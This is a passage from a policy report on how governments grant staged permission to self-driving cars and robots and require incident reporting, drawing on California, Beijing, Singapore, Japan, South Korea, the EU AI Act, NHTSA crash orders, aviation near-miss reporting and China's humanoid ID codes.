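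The two federal fines add up to about 0.02 percent of what GM had spent. Losing permission did far more damage to Cruise and was a much stronger deterrent than either fine. Within days of the suspension, Cruise had stopped its driverless cars across the country. Its chief executive resigned the following month, and the company then laid off about a quarter of its staff. GM said it closed the business because of growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the suspension was probably one cause among several.

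The case also shows that, under staged permission, a developer can meet every condition on paper while the authority sees only what the developer shows it. The DMV had no full recording of the collision for eleven days afterward because it relied on the company to supply one.

### A restriction that fits the fault

A regulator may put off suspending every driverless car because the step is so drastic. The 2026 rules let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operating weather instead. Since July 2026, the rules have also let a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law issue a notice to the manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026). Under the same rules, emergency officials can electronically close an area to driverless cars, and the company must direct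 its fleet to leave within two minutes.

The DMV imposed a targeted restriction on Waymo in November 2026. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and the next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo says the construction-zone incident caused no injuries or collisions. The company can still carry passengers on ordinary streets and test on freeways with a specialist in the car.

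*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, by Potter, reports that Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over the same fault and told federal regulators in June about more than a dozen such incursions. It resumed the rides later in the year, and the fault came back. To return to the freeways, Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. The company says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That could well be true even if the cars are still bad at construction zones, which is a reason to match the penalty to the fault. A city could likewise bar a robot from lifting people but let it keep carrying laundry.

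Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's DMV has no authority. Uber, by contrast, began testing in San Francisco without a permit in December 2016. When the DMV revoked the registrations of its 16 cars, Uber took them to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them and the rules were lighter. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe. A developer that can move to a neighboring jurisdiction can avoid staged permission altogether, and Chinese cities that compete for robot companies would face the same problem.

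### Beijing watches while the cars drive

Beijing opened its demonstration zone for automated driving in September 2020. It has grown from two roads to 60 square kilometres in the E-Town technology zone, and then to 600 square kilometres across three districts, according to *City drives forward development of autonomous vehicle technology* (Hao, 2025). The city also designated a zone for trying out new policies. The plan for that zone covered 225 square kilometres and about 143 kilometres of fast roads, and allowed the zone to expand with the city government's consent.

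The main difference from California is that Beijing collected data during the tests instead of waiting for the company's report. Under the city's 2020 road-test rules, every test car had to carry a monitoring device that sent live data to a supervision platform. The data included the car's position and speed, whether a person or the software was in control, what the sensors detected, any faults, and video from inside and outside the car. An outside body authorised by the city watched the platform and made spot checks. If the device failed, the car had to stop testing.

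Permission also came in smaller steps. A developer's cars had to cover 5,000 kilometres on a closed track before they went on a public road, and the first batch was limited to five cars. The developer could ask for a larger batch after another 5,000 kilometres on the road without a crash that was mainly its fault. To test without anyone in the driver's seat, it needed 30,000 kilometres.

Permission to carry passengers also expanded in stages. At 20,000 kilometres the developer could carry its own staff. At 50,000 it could recruit volunteers from the public, and at 100,000 it could leave out the engineer riding with the test driver if the volunteers agreed in writing. A hospital could follow the same order when testing a lifting robot, starting by lifting the developer's staff, who understand the machine and can brace themselves.

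Every three months, developers had to report each disengagement and submit a recording running from 90 seconds before it to 30 seconds after. Inspectors could then judge for themselves whether a disengagement mattered, which they could not do from an annual count.

After a crash, the developer had 24 hours to hand over its recordings and ten days to file a report. The recordings it had to hand over covered only the time before the crash, so in a case like Cruise's they would have ended before the dragging began. But the car's own recorder also had to keep the 30 seconds after the crash, which officials could request at any time, and they could also have looked at the live feed. If someone had checked, hiding the dragging would have been much harder in Beijing than in San Francisco.

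If a company submitted false data, the city could cancel all its test approvals and would accept no more applications from it. A company also had to stop testing and reapply after any major change to its driving system. This rule would be awkward for robots, because a developer may retrain a model every few weeks. A robot zone could instead require developers to repeat part of the entry test.

These trial rules led to permanent law. According to an official note on the draft regulation, the city wanted to write the zone's proven practices into law. By then, 31 companies had received test plates and driven more than 28 million kilometres. The Beijing Autonomous Vehicle Regulations took effect in April 2025. Developers now start with road tests, move to demonstrations with passengers or goods, and then apply for a safety assessment. Those that pass can apply to run a pilot service. Companies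 must upload operating data to a single city platform. Officials must publish a yearly evaluation, which the city can use when it redraws the zone.

A company that runs a pilot service without permission can lose its earnings and be fined between 30,000 and 100,000 yuan, which is less than some humanoids cost. The main deterrent, as in California, is the threat of exclusion from the roads.

Shanghai may go further. A draft revision of its testing rules describes a public platform that would collect test data, monitor the vehicles and supply training data to the industry. Such a platform would be close to a publicly backed data facility with access conditions. Developers would hand over records in exchange for road access, and other developers would learn from those records. A robot zone could share recordings of slips and recoveries in the same way, though developers would want to know in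 advance which of their records the platform would pass on to competitors.

Live monitoring does not prevent every failure. In March 2026 dozens of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the streets of Wuhan and stranded their passengers. According to unnamed sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), China then stopped issuing new permits for such vehicles and told cities with pilots to carry out checks. One company's fault held up its competitors. This gives careful companies a reason to support strict rules, but they cannot protect their own permission just by behaving well.

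### Singapore's test circuit

Singapore requires a self-driving vehicle to pass an assessment at a public test facility before it goes onto public roads. The facility is a closed circuit at Nanyang Technological University with traffic lights, a bus stop and equipment that imitates heavy rain. A vehicle that passes can then use approved public roads with a safety driver. The approved network began in 2015 with six kilometres in one business district, and in 2019 the government announced that it would open more than 1,000 kilometres in the west of the island. Parliament changed the Road Traffic Act in 2017 so that the transport ministry could write rules for trials and revise them quickly.

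The circuit influences developers because the road authority requires the assessment. Mcity, a closed track that the University of Michigan opened in 2015, has similar streets and signals, but no road authority requires an assessment there. The university can set safety rules and send away visitors who ignore them, but a company that dislikes the rules can hire another track or build its own, as Waymo did on a former air force base in California.

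A robot data centre is more like Mcity than like Singapore's circuit. It would gain a good deal of influence if a hospital authority or city admitted only robots that had passed through it.

Freshfields' *Embodied AI decoded #1* (2026) describes Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as an exception to the country's practice of leaving AI to existing regulators. Under the Act, the national government can permit driverless passenger services, but a service that resembles a taxi also needs consent from the local taxi licensing authority. For a lifting robot, the equivalent would be national safety approval plus the agreement of the hospital or care authority where it would operate.

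### Robots on the pavement in Japan and South Korea

Japan has tested robots in special zones for more than twenty years. From 2003 a zone in Fukuoka made it easier for researchers to test two-legged robots on public streets. In 2011 the city of Tsukuba began letting people ride small self-balancing vehicles on its pavements, under conditions that ordinary traffic law did not allow. In 2015 the government opened that kind of trial to the rest of the country.

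Japan's rules for delivery robots developed in a similar way. Companies ran trials under individual police permits, with close supervision at first. An amendment to the Road Traffic Act, passed in April 2022 and in force since April 2023, lets small, remotely supervised robots use pavements at up to 6 kilometres an hour. Operators now notify the authorities in advance instead of applying for a permit. The government gave up some control after it had learned more about the machines from the trials.

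The national and prefectural governments built the Fukushima Robot Test Field on about 50 hectares near the damaged nuclear plant, and it opened fully in 2020. It has a mock factory, a tunnel, a flooded street and a runway, where teams can test disaster robots and drones without endangering anyone. Like Mcity, it can set conditions for its users but has little influence over developers who test elsewhere. Developers need it mainly because few companies would build facilities like the flooded street themselves.

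South Korea offers the clearest example of a route from exemption to certificate. Its law once treated delivery robots as vehicles, which barred them from pavements. In 2019 the government began to grant temporary exemptions, and the robot maker Robotis received one for trials in Seoul. At first a worker had to walk beside the robot, which removed most of the benefit of using it, but officials relaxed this rule as the trials went on.

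Changes to two laws in late 2023 allowed robots that weigh no more than 500 kilograms and travel at no more than 15 kilometres an hour to use pavements. Each robot must pass a safety certification with 16 tests, including one on crossing the road, and its operator must carry insurance. The first robots received certificates in early 2024. Developers had an incentive to accept the trial conditions because certification gave them access to pavements across the country.

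Beijing also has trial rules for unmanned delivery vehicles. The rules treat machines between 1.5 and 3 metres long much like bicycles, with a limit of 15 kilometres an hour in the bicycle lane. A company may not make deliveries or charge for them during road tests, but it can do both at the next stage, called commercial demonstration. Having to wait for revenue gives the company a financial reason to complete the road tests properly.

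Experience in Japan and South Korea shows that trials can lead to permanent law. It is weaker evidence that staged trials made the robots safer, because neither country had a comparison group and small robots moving at walking speed rarely injure anyone seriously. A machine that lifts people is far more dangerous, so officials should expect to keep it in the early stages for longer.

### Sandboxes under the EU's AI Act

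The European Union has tried to write staged permission into a general law on AI. The law's regulatory sandboxes let a developer test its system for a limited time under a national authority's supervision, following a plan the two have agreed. The authority can suspend the test if it finds a serious risk that the developer cannot reduce. When the test ends, the authority writes a report on what the developer did and learned, and the developer can use this report when it seeks approval for its product. A developer that follows the plan in good faith avoids administrative fines under the law but must still compensate anyone it injures.

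The Act also allows some tests in real conditions outside a sandbox. The developer submits a plan to the authority and registers the test, which can normally last up to six months and be extended once by the same length. The developer must get informed consent from participants, who can leave at any time, and must report serious incidents. As first passed, the Act allowed such tests for systems in a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and education, but not for AI that works as a safety component of machinery, a restriction that excluded many robots. The European Commission later proposed amending the Act to extend real-world testing to AI in regulated products.

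The 2026 amendment also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Freshfields gives the new dates as December 2027 and, for many AI systems built into regulated products, August 2028. Until then, a robot developer has less reason to enter a sandbox, because the fines it would avoid do not yet apply to most of its work, though a small company might still want the advice a sandbox offers.

Sandboxes have not yet had time to change permanent law for robots. The authorities that run them are also in a different bargaining position from California's, because a European developer can usually test a robot in its own hall, or in a willing customer's factory, without joining a sandbox. The authorities can offer legal certainty, but that appeals most to companies that already intend to comply with the law. Voluntary conditions at a data centre have the same problem.

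### Where a government controls the door

Requiring permission gives an authority leverage over developers on public roads because they need the roads and the authority can refuse access. A factory owner can usually bring in a new robot without asking anyone, as long as the machine meets product and workplace safety law, and a resident can let one into their home. Staged permission would need new legislation to apply in factories or homes.

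Several other places do have a public body that controls access. The powers in this table vary by country, and the last column is inferred from the vehicle schemes.

| Place | Who decides whether a robot may enter | How permission could grow |
|---|---|---|
| Pavements and parks | City, police or transport authority | From one route to a district, with a limit on the number of robots |
| Public hospitals | Hospital managers and the health authority | From an empty ward to staff volunteers, then selected patients |
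| Care homes | The operator, under a public regulator or funder | From one home to others run by the same operator |
| Libraries, stations and public offices | The public body that runs the building | From closing time to quiet hours, then normal opening |
| Private factories | The owner, within workplace safety law | Only as a condition of public money or a public contract |
| Private homes | The resident, within product safety law | Only as a condition of public money, such as a care subsidy |

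Cities already use this power on pavements. In December 2017 San Francisco limited delivery robots to testing on quieter streets, with no more than three per company and nine in the whole city, and required a person to stay within 30 feet of each. The city could learn something about near misses from nine robots, but a company could hardly build a business on so few. A cap that low is in effect a ban unless the authority says in advance what record a company would need for the cap to be raised.

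Hospitals and care homes matter most for dangerous machines. A city that ran the lifting station and also funded ten care homes could let a developer into the first home after its robot had lifted dummies 1,000 times at the station. A nurse would stay beside the robot, and the home would send a live feed to the station. After 500 lifts of staff volunteers without a drop, the robot could lift residents who had agreed to it. A drop would send the developer back a stage, and a developer that concealed one would lose access to all ten homes. These lift counts are invented, and they are too small to prove that drops are rare, just as 50,000 miles is too few to prove that a car is safe. The nurse would therefore have to stay until the city had far more evidence.

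The city would have real influence in this example because the care homes are the customers, and a developer can't find other customers as easily as it can replace the station's recordings with its own. Qingdao is well placed to try this, since the civil affairs bureau that leads its elder-care robot centre also provides the care settings. Regions in China's real-scene training programme could try it too, because each has to choose at least 20 kinds of workplace for robots and could decide which of them a developer enters first.

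A city has much less leverage over the maker of a warehouse robot, who may never need access to a public building. Using hospital access as leverage also raises an ethical problem that road access does not, because patients are frailer than most pedestrians and may feel unable to refuse. A city that opened its wards mainly to gain influence over developers would put the risk on the wrong people, so it should admit a robot only where patients stand to benefit from it.

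Developers will also ask not to repeat every stage in every city. Beijing's regulations let officials simplify the process for a company that has already run similar tests elsewhere. This saves money, but it makes one city's permission depend on how carefully another city checked. A hospital that accepts results from another city should therefore ask for the recordings of failed lifts as well as the certificate.

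## Incident reporting as a condition of public support

A hospital can review recordings of a robot's failed lifts only if somebody kept them. The city that funds the patient-lifting station could make record-keeping and reporting a condition of its money, but a requirement only to "report all incidents" would be too vague to work. The contract has to specify what triggers a report, who files it and by when, which sensor records go with it, who reads it, what the public sees, and how a report leads to a change.

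### A blow to the shoulder

Suppose an operator is using a headset and two hand controllers to guide a humanoid robot as it lifts a dummy. She puts the controllers down to rest, and the robot stops with its arms out. A second operator steps in to straighten the dummy. When the first operator picks up the controllers, she holds them 30 centimetres higher than before, and the robot swings its arms up to match. One forearm hits the second operator on the shoulder. He is startled but unhurt, and everyone could easily carry on working.

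If he had been bending over the dummy, the arm would have hit his head. Facilities should therefore have to report any unplanned contact between a robot and a person, even if it hurts no one. The rule should be limited to unplanned contact because a robot that lifts people has to touch them. It should also apply whether a person or the robot was in control. People guide most of the robots at a data centre, so a rule limited to robots acting on their own would miss most accidents there.

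The company that runs the station files the report, because it holds the robots' logs and has the contract with the city. It sends a short notice within 24 hours and a full account within ten days. Both operators can add their own statements without showing them to the company.

The company also saves everything from one minute before the contact until someone switches the robot off, so that the recording doesn't end too early, as the video that Cruise showed to regulators did. At 185 megabytes a second, the teleoperation rate that Liu and colleagues cite, two minutes of data come to about 22 gigabytes, which costs very little to store. The most useful record in this case is the position of the controllers, which shows the 30-centimetre gap when the operator took control again. Camera footage alone might have made her look careless.

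A city safety engineer reads the notice the next day, searches earlier reports and finds the same jump at two other stations, where nobody was standing in the way. The software supplier then changes the program so the arms stay still until the controllers line up with them. The centre tells staff to pause the robot before anyone steps within reach.

The report should also include the episode number so that staff can label the recording as a failure before anyone sells it. Otherwise, a customer's robot could learn from the recording to swing its arms up halfway through a lift.

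The table sets out a suggested scheme for three levels of severity, which borrows from the rules for self-driving cars, laboratories and aviation.

| Event | Who files | Deadline | Sensor record | Who reads it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | The company running the station | By phone at once, in writing within 24 hours | The whole session | The city and the labour authority | A full account without names |
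| Unplanned contact without injury | The company running the station | 24 hours, with a full account in ten days | One minute before contact until the robot is off | The city | A monthly summary |
| Near miss | Anyone who saw it, voluntarily | Ten days | A short clip, if one exists | An outside body | Patterns across many centres |

### What American car companies have to report

The best-tested model for the mandatory reports is a standing order on crashes that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first issued in 2021. It binds only the companies it names, of which there were 106 in 2026. It covers both self-driving cars and "Level 2" cars, which steer and control their speed while a human driver stays responsible.

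Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company has five calendar days to report a crash on a public road if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For self-driving cars, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needed towing. Companies must report less serious crashes of self-driving cars monthly if the crash caused more than $1,000 of damage, the self-driving car hit something, or it was the only vehicle involved.

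Two definitions in the order make it hard for companies to avoid reporting. A crash counts if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company must still report if its software hands control back just before impact. The reporting period begins when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if nobody has verified it. A company that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

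The order can also cover crashes involving a remote operator. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a Model Y crash that Tesla reported as a remote-operator collision. A robot centre would need the same reporting category from the first day.

The current terms come from an April 2025 amendment that took effect that June. Before then, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that this forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. Companies usually phoned about the worst crashes anyway. The amendment also ended most duplicate reports and the monthly forms companies filed when they had nothing to report. NHTSA now expects about 9,600 reports a year, at roughly two hours and $250 each. At that rate,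 a robot centre filing five reports a week would need about a quarter of one person's working time.

More controversially, Level 2 crashes no longer have to be reported if the only serious consequence is that a car needed towing. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* argues that the government should have strengthened crash reporting for Level 2 cars instead.

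NHTSA decided in 2026 to keep the order unchanged. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, it asks the White House budget office to approve three more years of data collection. The order runs until April 2028. In May 2026 the agency was still planning a regulation that would make the order's duties permanent. Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements* reports that it had announced an earlier date for proposing one.

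A closer parallel to a condition on public support was AV STEP, a voluntary programme that NHTSA proposed. Companies would have accepted closer review and supplied more data in exchange for an easier route to exemptions from federal vehicle rules. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), so the programme will provide no evidence of how much reporting companies would accept for such a benefit.

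### Recalls and crash rates

Crashes that injure no one can be useful evidence. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars because the cars could hit gates, chains and similar barriers. The company had counted 16 such collisions since 2022. None had injured anyone, so a reporting order limited to injuries would not have covered them.

An earlier case shows why one report can matter for an entire fleet. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and both cars wrongly predicted where it would go. Waymo recalled the software in 444 cars. Robots that share a model will probably make the same mistake in the same situation, which two human drivers would be unlikely to do. Waymo might have fixed both faults without the order, since it tracks its own crashes and talks to NHTSA directly.

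The reports have also let researchers compare self-driving cars with human drivers. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Kusano and colleagues, most of whom work at Waymo, combined the company's crash reports with its mileage. They found that the cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Outsiders can check the crashes against NHTSA's public files, but they have to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

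Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) compared 2,100 crashes of automated cars, taken partly from the order's data, with 35,113 crashes of human drivers. Self-driving cars did better in most conditions, but their odds of a crash were 5.25 times as high at dawn or dusk and about twice as high when turning. Because the study compared crashes without accounting for mileage, it is better at showing where automated cars have trouble than how dangerous they are per mile.

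### What the crash reports leave out

NHTSA doesn't make companies report how many cars they run or how far the cars drive. If one company has 20 crashes in 10 million miles and another has 5 in 1 million, the second looks safer by number of crashes, but its crash rate is two and a half times as high. When commenters asked for mileage, the agency replied that its reporting order is an early-warning system and is not meant for comparing companies. A robot centre could easily report how much its robots operate, because it already counts hours and episodes. The city should require both counts every month, including from centres with no incidents.

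Reporting is also uneven. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, warns that a company whose cars transmit detailed records may report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. Consumer Reports (2026) gives two examples involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later from social media, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators called. Ford had been collecting data from its vehicles to evaluate the system, but had not designed that programme to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports wants companies that can monitor their vehicles to have a duty to find and report crashes. A robot centre's contract could treat the centre as knowing about anything its own sensors recorded.

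Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. These are among the details an outsider would most want to know. A company can fairly ask to protect technical details in the account, but Consumer Reports argues that what happened on a public road should rarely be secret. A centre could avoid much of the dispute by including two boxes on its form, a public one for what the robot did and a confidential one for how the software works.

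A self-driving car can cause harm without crashing, for example by blocking an ambulance. In July 2026 NHTSA's head told self-driving companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A lifting robot could similarly cause harm by freezing with a patient in its arms. NHTSA has refused to add near misses to the order because of the extra work for companies.

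### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation deals with near misses through a separate system. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and barely cleared the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

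The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences. NASA has run the programme since 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe what went wrong. NASA's analysts may phone them with questions before removing their names and returning the part of the form that identifies them. The analysts have received roughly two million reports and send out alerts when they see a hazard.

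A pilot who reports a violation within ten days gets limited protection. If the FAA finds out about the violation some other way, it can still put the violation on record, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. This does not apply to deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or to pilots with a recent record of violations. A separate rule requires airlines to notify federal investigators immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents.

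NASA's aviation incident reports are voluntary, so they cannot be used to measure how often something happens. They are more useful for learning why it happened, because a pilot who expects no punishment can admit to being tired or confused. Mandatory reports are better for counting incidents, but a company that fears a penalty will have its lawyers word them carefully.

A confidential channel suits reports of near misses at a data centre, while reports of any contact between a robot and a person should be compulsory. A camera may show a robot's arm passing close to someone's head, but only the operator knows that her headset had been lagging all morning. The NIH draft for laboratories divides reports in a similar way.

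The aviation model needs two changes. First, the reporting channel has to hide names from the employer as well as the city, because a pilot mainly fears the regulator, while a robot operator hired through a labour agency probably fears losing the next shift. Anonymity is hard to protect at one small centre, where everybody knows who worked at which station on a given night, so one outside body could collect reports from dozens of centres and publish a pattern only when several centres had reported it. Second, each centre's own software should flag emergency stops and sudden forces automatically, so that the incident count does not depend on operators' willingness to report.

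### Injury records for robots at work

No country has an equivalent of the NHTSA order for robots in general. The American evidence comes from workplace records that cover every kind of machine. Employers must report a death to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours.

Sanders and colleagues (2024) searched these severe-injury reports for 2015 to 2022 and found 77 accidents involving robots. Fixed robots caused 66 injuries in 54 of the accidents, mostly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 27 injuries in the other 23, mainly broken legs and feet. Layne (2023) used different records to count deaths and found 41 between 1992 and 2017. In 78 percent of them, a robot struck the worker, often during maintenance.

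These studies support the rule that staff should pause a robot before stepping within reach, but they show very little about learned behaviour. The forms have no field for whether the robot was following a fixed program or a trained model, and researchers have to find incidents involving robots by searching the written descriptions. The totals are also too low, because the severe-injury files leave out many states that run their own safety agencies. Nobody knows how many hours people spent working near robots, so researchers cannot calculate an injury rate.

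China also has a general rule, a 2007 regulation that gives the head of a business one hour to report a work accident that causes casualties or direct economic loss. The regulation applies to robot data centres, but it does not cover a blow from a robot if nobody is injured and nothing is broken.

### What European law will add

Of these duties, only the one in the EU's AI Act deals specifically with AI. The company that supplies a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if someone died. The limit is two days for widespread incidents and disruption of critical infrastructure. An incident is serious if it leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The company must then investigate, and until it has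 told the authorities, it may not change the system in ways that could hide the cause. A robot maker that updates its model every night would have to save a copy of the version involved in the incident.

This duty will matter for robots only when the postponed rules on high-risk systems apply, in December 2027 or August 2028. Freshfields explains that the later date is for AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside assessment. That probably includes many robots whose learned software performs a safety function. A maker may be able to keep a robot out of the high-risk category if its learned model only chooses movements and a conventional controller limits speed and force.

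The Act also excludes most research and testing done before a product goes on the market, except tests in real-world conditions. The blow to the shoulder would fall outside the Act for three separate reasons: nobody was hurt, no AI was in control, and the robot was still collecting data.

Two other EU laws fill some of the gaps. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires manufacturers to consider how a machine's behaviour might evolve after sale and to warn authorities if they find that a machine is dangerous. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied to consumer products since December 2024, requires manufacturers to report, without undue delay, any accident in which their product killed someone or seriously harmed their health. It also makes a product's learning functions a factor in assessing whether the product is safe.

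| Rule | What triggers a report | Learned behaviour | Home robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| US severe-injury reports | Death, amputation, loss of an eye or hospital admission at work | Covered, but the form does not identify it | Only when an employee is hurt |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Serious incident with a high-risk system on the market | The main subject, if the system is high-risk | Only if high-risk |
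| EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | The maker finds that a machine presents a risk | Part of the maker's risk assessment | Some; other laws cover many household appliances |
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Death or serious harm from a consumer product | Covered whatever the cause | Yes |

None of these rules would require a report of the blow to the shoulder. General law mostly deals with harm that is already serious, which is the strongest reason for a city to put the reporting duty in its own contract.

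### A 29-character identity for every humanoid

An incident report is more useful if an investigator can find out what the robot had learned and from whom. China has built part of the system this would require. A standards committee under the industry ministry launched a platform for tracking humanoids on 22 May 2026, according to Trivium China's *Humanoid robots get ID cards* (2026). This is the E-Town platform, which already covers more than 28,000 robots.

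TechNode's *China launches first humanoid robot lifecycle management platform in Beijing* (2026) reports that each robot gets a code when it leaves the factory. Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) explains that the code has 29 characters: two for the country, four for the company, six for the model and 17 for the individual machine. The platform is meant to follow the robot from development through sale and repair to recycling. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* adds that the platform logs joint wear, battery status and AI training data.

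Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that a new specification for managing humanoids makes the code compulsory. Beijing Daily lists preventing risks and establishing responsibility among the platform's purposes, but mentions no duty to report an injury.

The code could help investigators trace an injury to the data behind it. Suppose the data centre forgot to label the recording of the blow and sold it. A year later, a humanoid in a care home swings its arm up during a lift and hits a resident. The home reports the robot's code and the time. Investigators use the maker's update log to find which software version was running, and the training record for that version to find its datasets. The lifecycle record for one of those datasets leads them to the centre, and they find the unlabelled recording. The maker can then look up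 every other robot with the same software before another resident gets hurt.

The 29 characters identify only the machine, whose software may change every week, so the maker has to log each version with its installation date. If the training record listed only "company data", investigators could not trace it to any centre. Even complete records would not prove the cause, because a model may learn from thousands of hours of recordings and the fault may lie in a sensor or in how the home used the robot. To test whether a particular recording was to blame, investigators could retrain the model without it and repeat the lift with a dummy.

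The platform could also avoid the American problem of missing mileage. It already has a count of registered robots, and battery records could show roughly how many hours each one worked. If accident reports were also compulsory, officials could calculate injuries per thousand hours worked for each robot model.

Those same battery records are a privacy problem in a home, since they suggest when people are in and when they need help. The public part of the system is less intrusive, since a passer-by who scans a robot's code with a phone will see its manufacturer, model and production date, according to Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026). But an accident report with a full code and an exact date could identify a household. NHTSA has a workable solution for cars, which is to withhold the last six characters of the vehicle identification number and the day of the crash,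 and add a separate label that lets researchers see when the same car appears again.

Makers have commercial objections too. If a company numbers its robots in order, a rival can estimate its output from a few machines. When the highest serial number among $k$ robots is $m$, a standard estimate of the total is

$$N \approx m + \frac{m}{k} - 1$$

so a rival who had seen nine robots, the highest numbered 4,500, would put the total at about 5,000. Random serial numbers would prevent this.

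The list of training datasets is more sensitive because it shows who supplied a maker and what data the maker thinks is worth buying. Makers would resist putting the list on a platform where competitors or officials could browse it. They might accept depositing an encrypted copy that investigators could open only after an incident, with a digital fingerprint on the platform to show whether anyone had altered the list since.

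## Who would set and enforce the conditions

Someone has to decide when investigators may open a maker's sealed list of datasets, and act when a developer breaks a rule. Whoever pays for the data centre is the obvious candidate but may have a conflict of interest. A city, for example, usually pays because it wants a local robot industry. If it has spent 100 million yuan on a centre, it will be slow to close the patient-lifting station after an injury, especially if the robot's maker employs several hundred people nearby.

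### What happened to the Atomic Energy Commission

American nuclear power is the best-known case of this conflict. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage companies to build reactors and to license those reactors for safety. In 1956 the AEC's safety advisers wrote that they did not know enough to be sure that an experimental reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The AEC kept their letter from the public and issued a construction permit. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was injured. The AEC also withheld until 1973 a 1965 study in which scientists working for it estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill as many as 45,000 people.

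Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. It gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and promotion to a research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The NRC had no reactor programme to defend, which removed the formal conflict between licensing and promotion.

Attitudes changed more slowly, partly because much of the NRC's staff came from the AEC. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC's practices. Separating the agencies also had not created a working system for sharing warnings. A valve stuck open during the accident, as a similar one had at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier. Engineers at the reactors' manufacturer had urged new instructions, but nobody sent them to the operators at Three Mile Island.

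It also did not stop the regulator from worrying about companies' costs. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid and left only a thin liner. The NRC had let the plant postpone an inspection, and its inspector general concluded that it had done so largely to spare the owner money.

The split also left out most of the government's own nuclear sites. Weapons plants stayed with the promotional side, which kept checking their safety itself. Congress created an outside safety board for the plants in 1988, but the board can only recommend changes. A robot data centre checked by the city that owns it is in much the same position as those plants.

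Independent regulators can also be too cautious. Critics blame the NRC for slow and expensive licensing, and in 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. A robot regulator might develop the same problem if it were blamed for every injury but got no credit for useful robots.

### Robot makers on China's standards committee

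China's industry ministry wants 10,000 humanoid robots at work, and it also chairs the committee that writes the standards for them. SESEC's *MIIT Establishes New Technical Committee for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* reports that the committee has 76 members and that more than half come from companies, all of them Chinese-owned. The vice-chairs include Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, and Peng Zhihui, a co-founder of AgiBot. Two other vice-chairs run state-owned innovation centres in Beijing and Shanghai.

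SESEC's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026) includes several people from organisations that collect robot data, such as Leju, UBTech, JD.com and the innovation centres in Beijing and Hubei. It includes nobody from a hospital, care home, trade union, insurer or consumer group. One member comes from an institute under the Ministry of Emergency Management. The ministry oversees workplace safety, but the institute studies natural hazards, so that member is probably there for rescue robots.

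Peng told China Daily (2026) that standardisation is "an accelerator for industrial implementation". A good safety standard can speed adoption, since a hospital is more likely to buy a robot it trusts, but a duty to report every unplanned collision is less likely to do so because it costs the maker money and may embarrass it.

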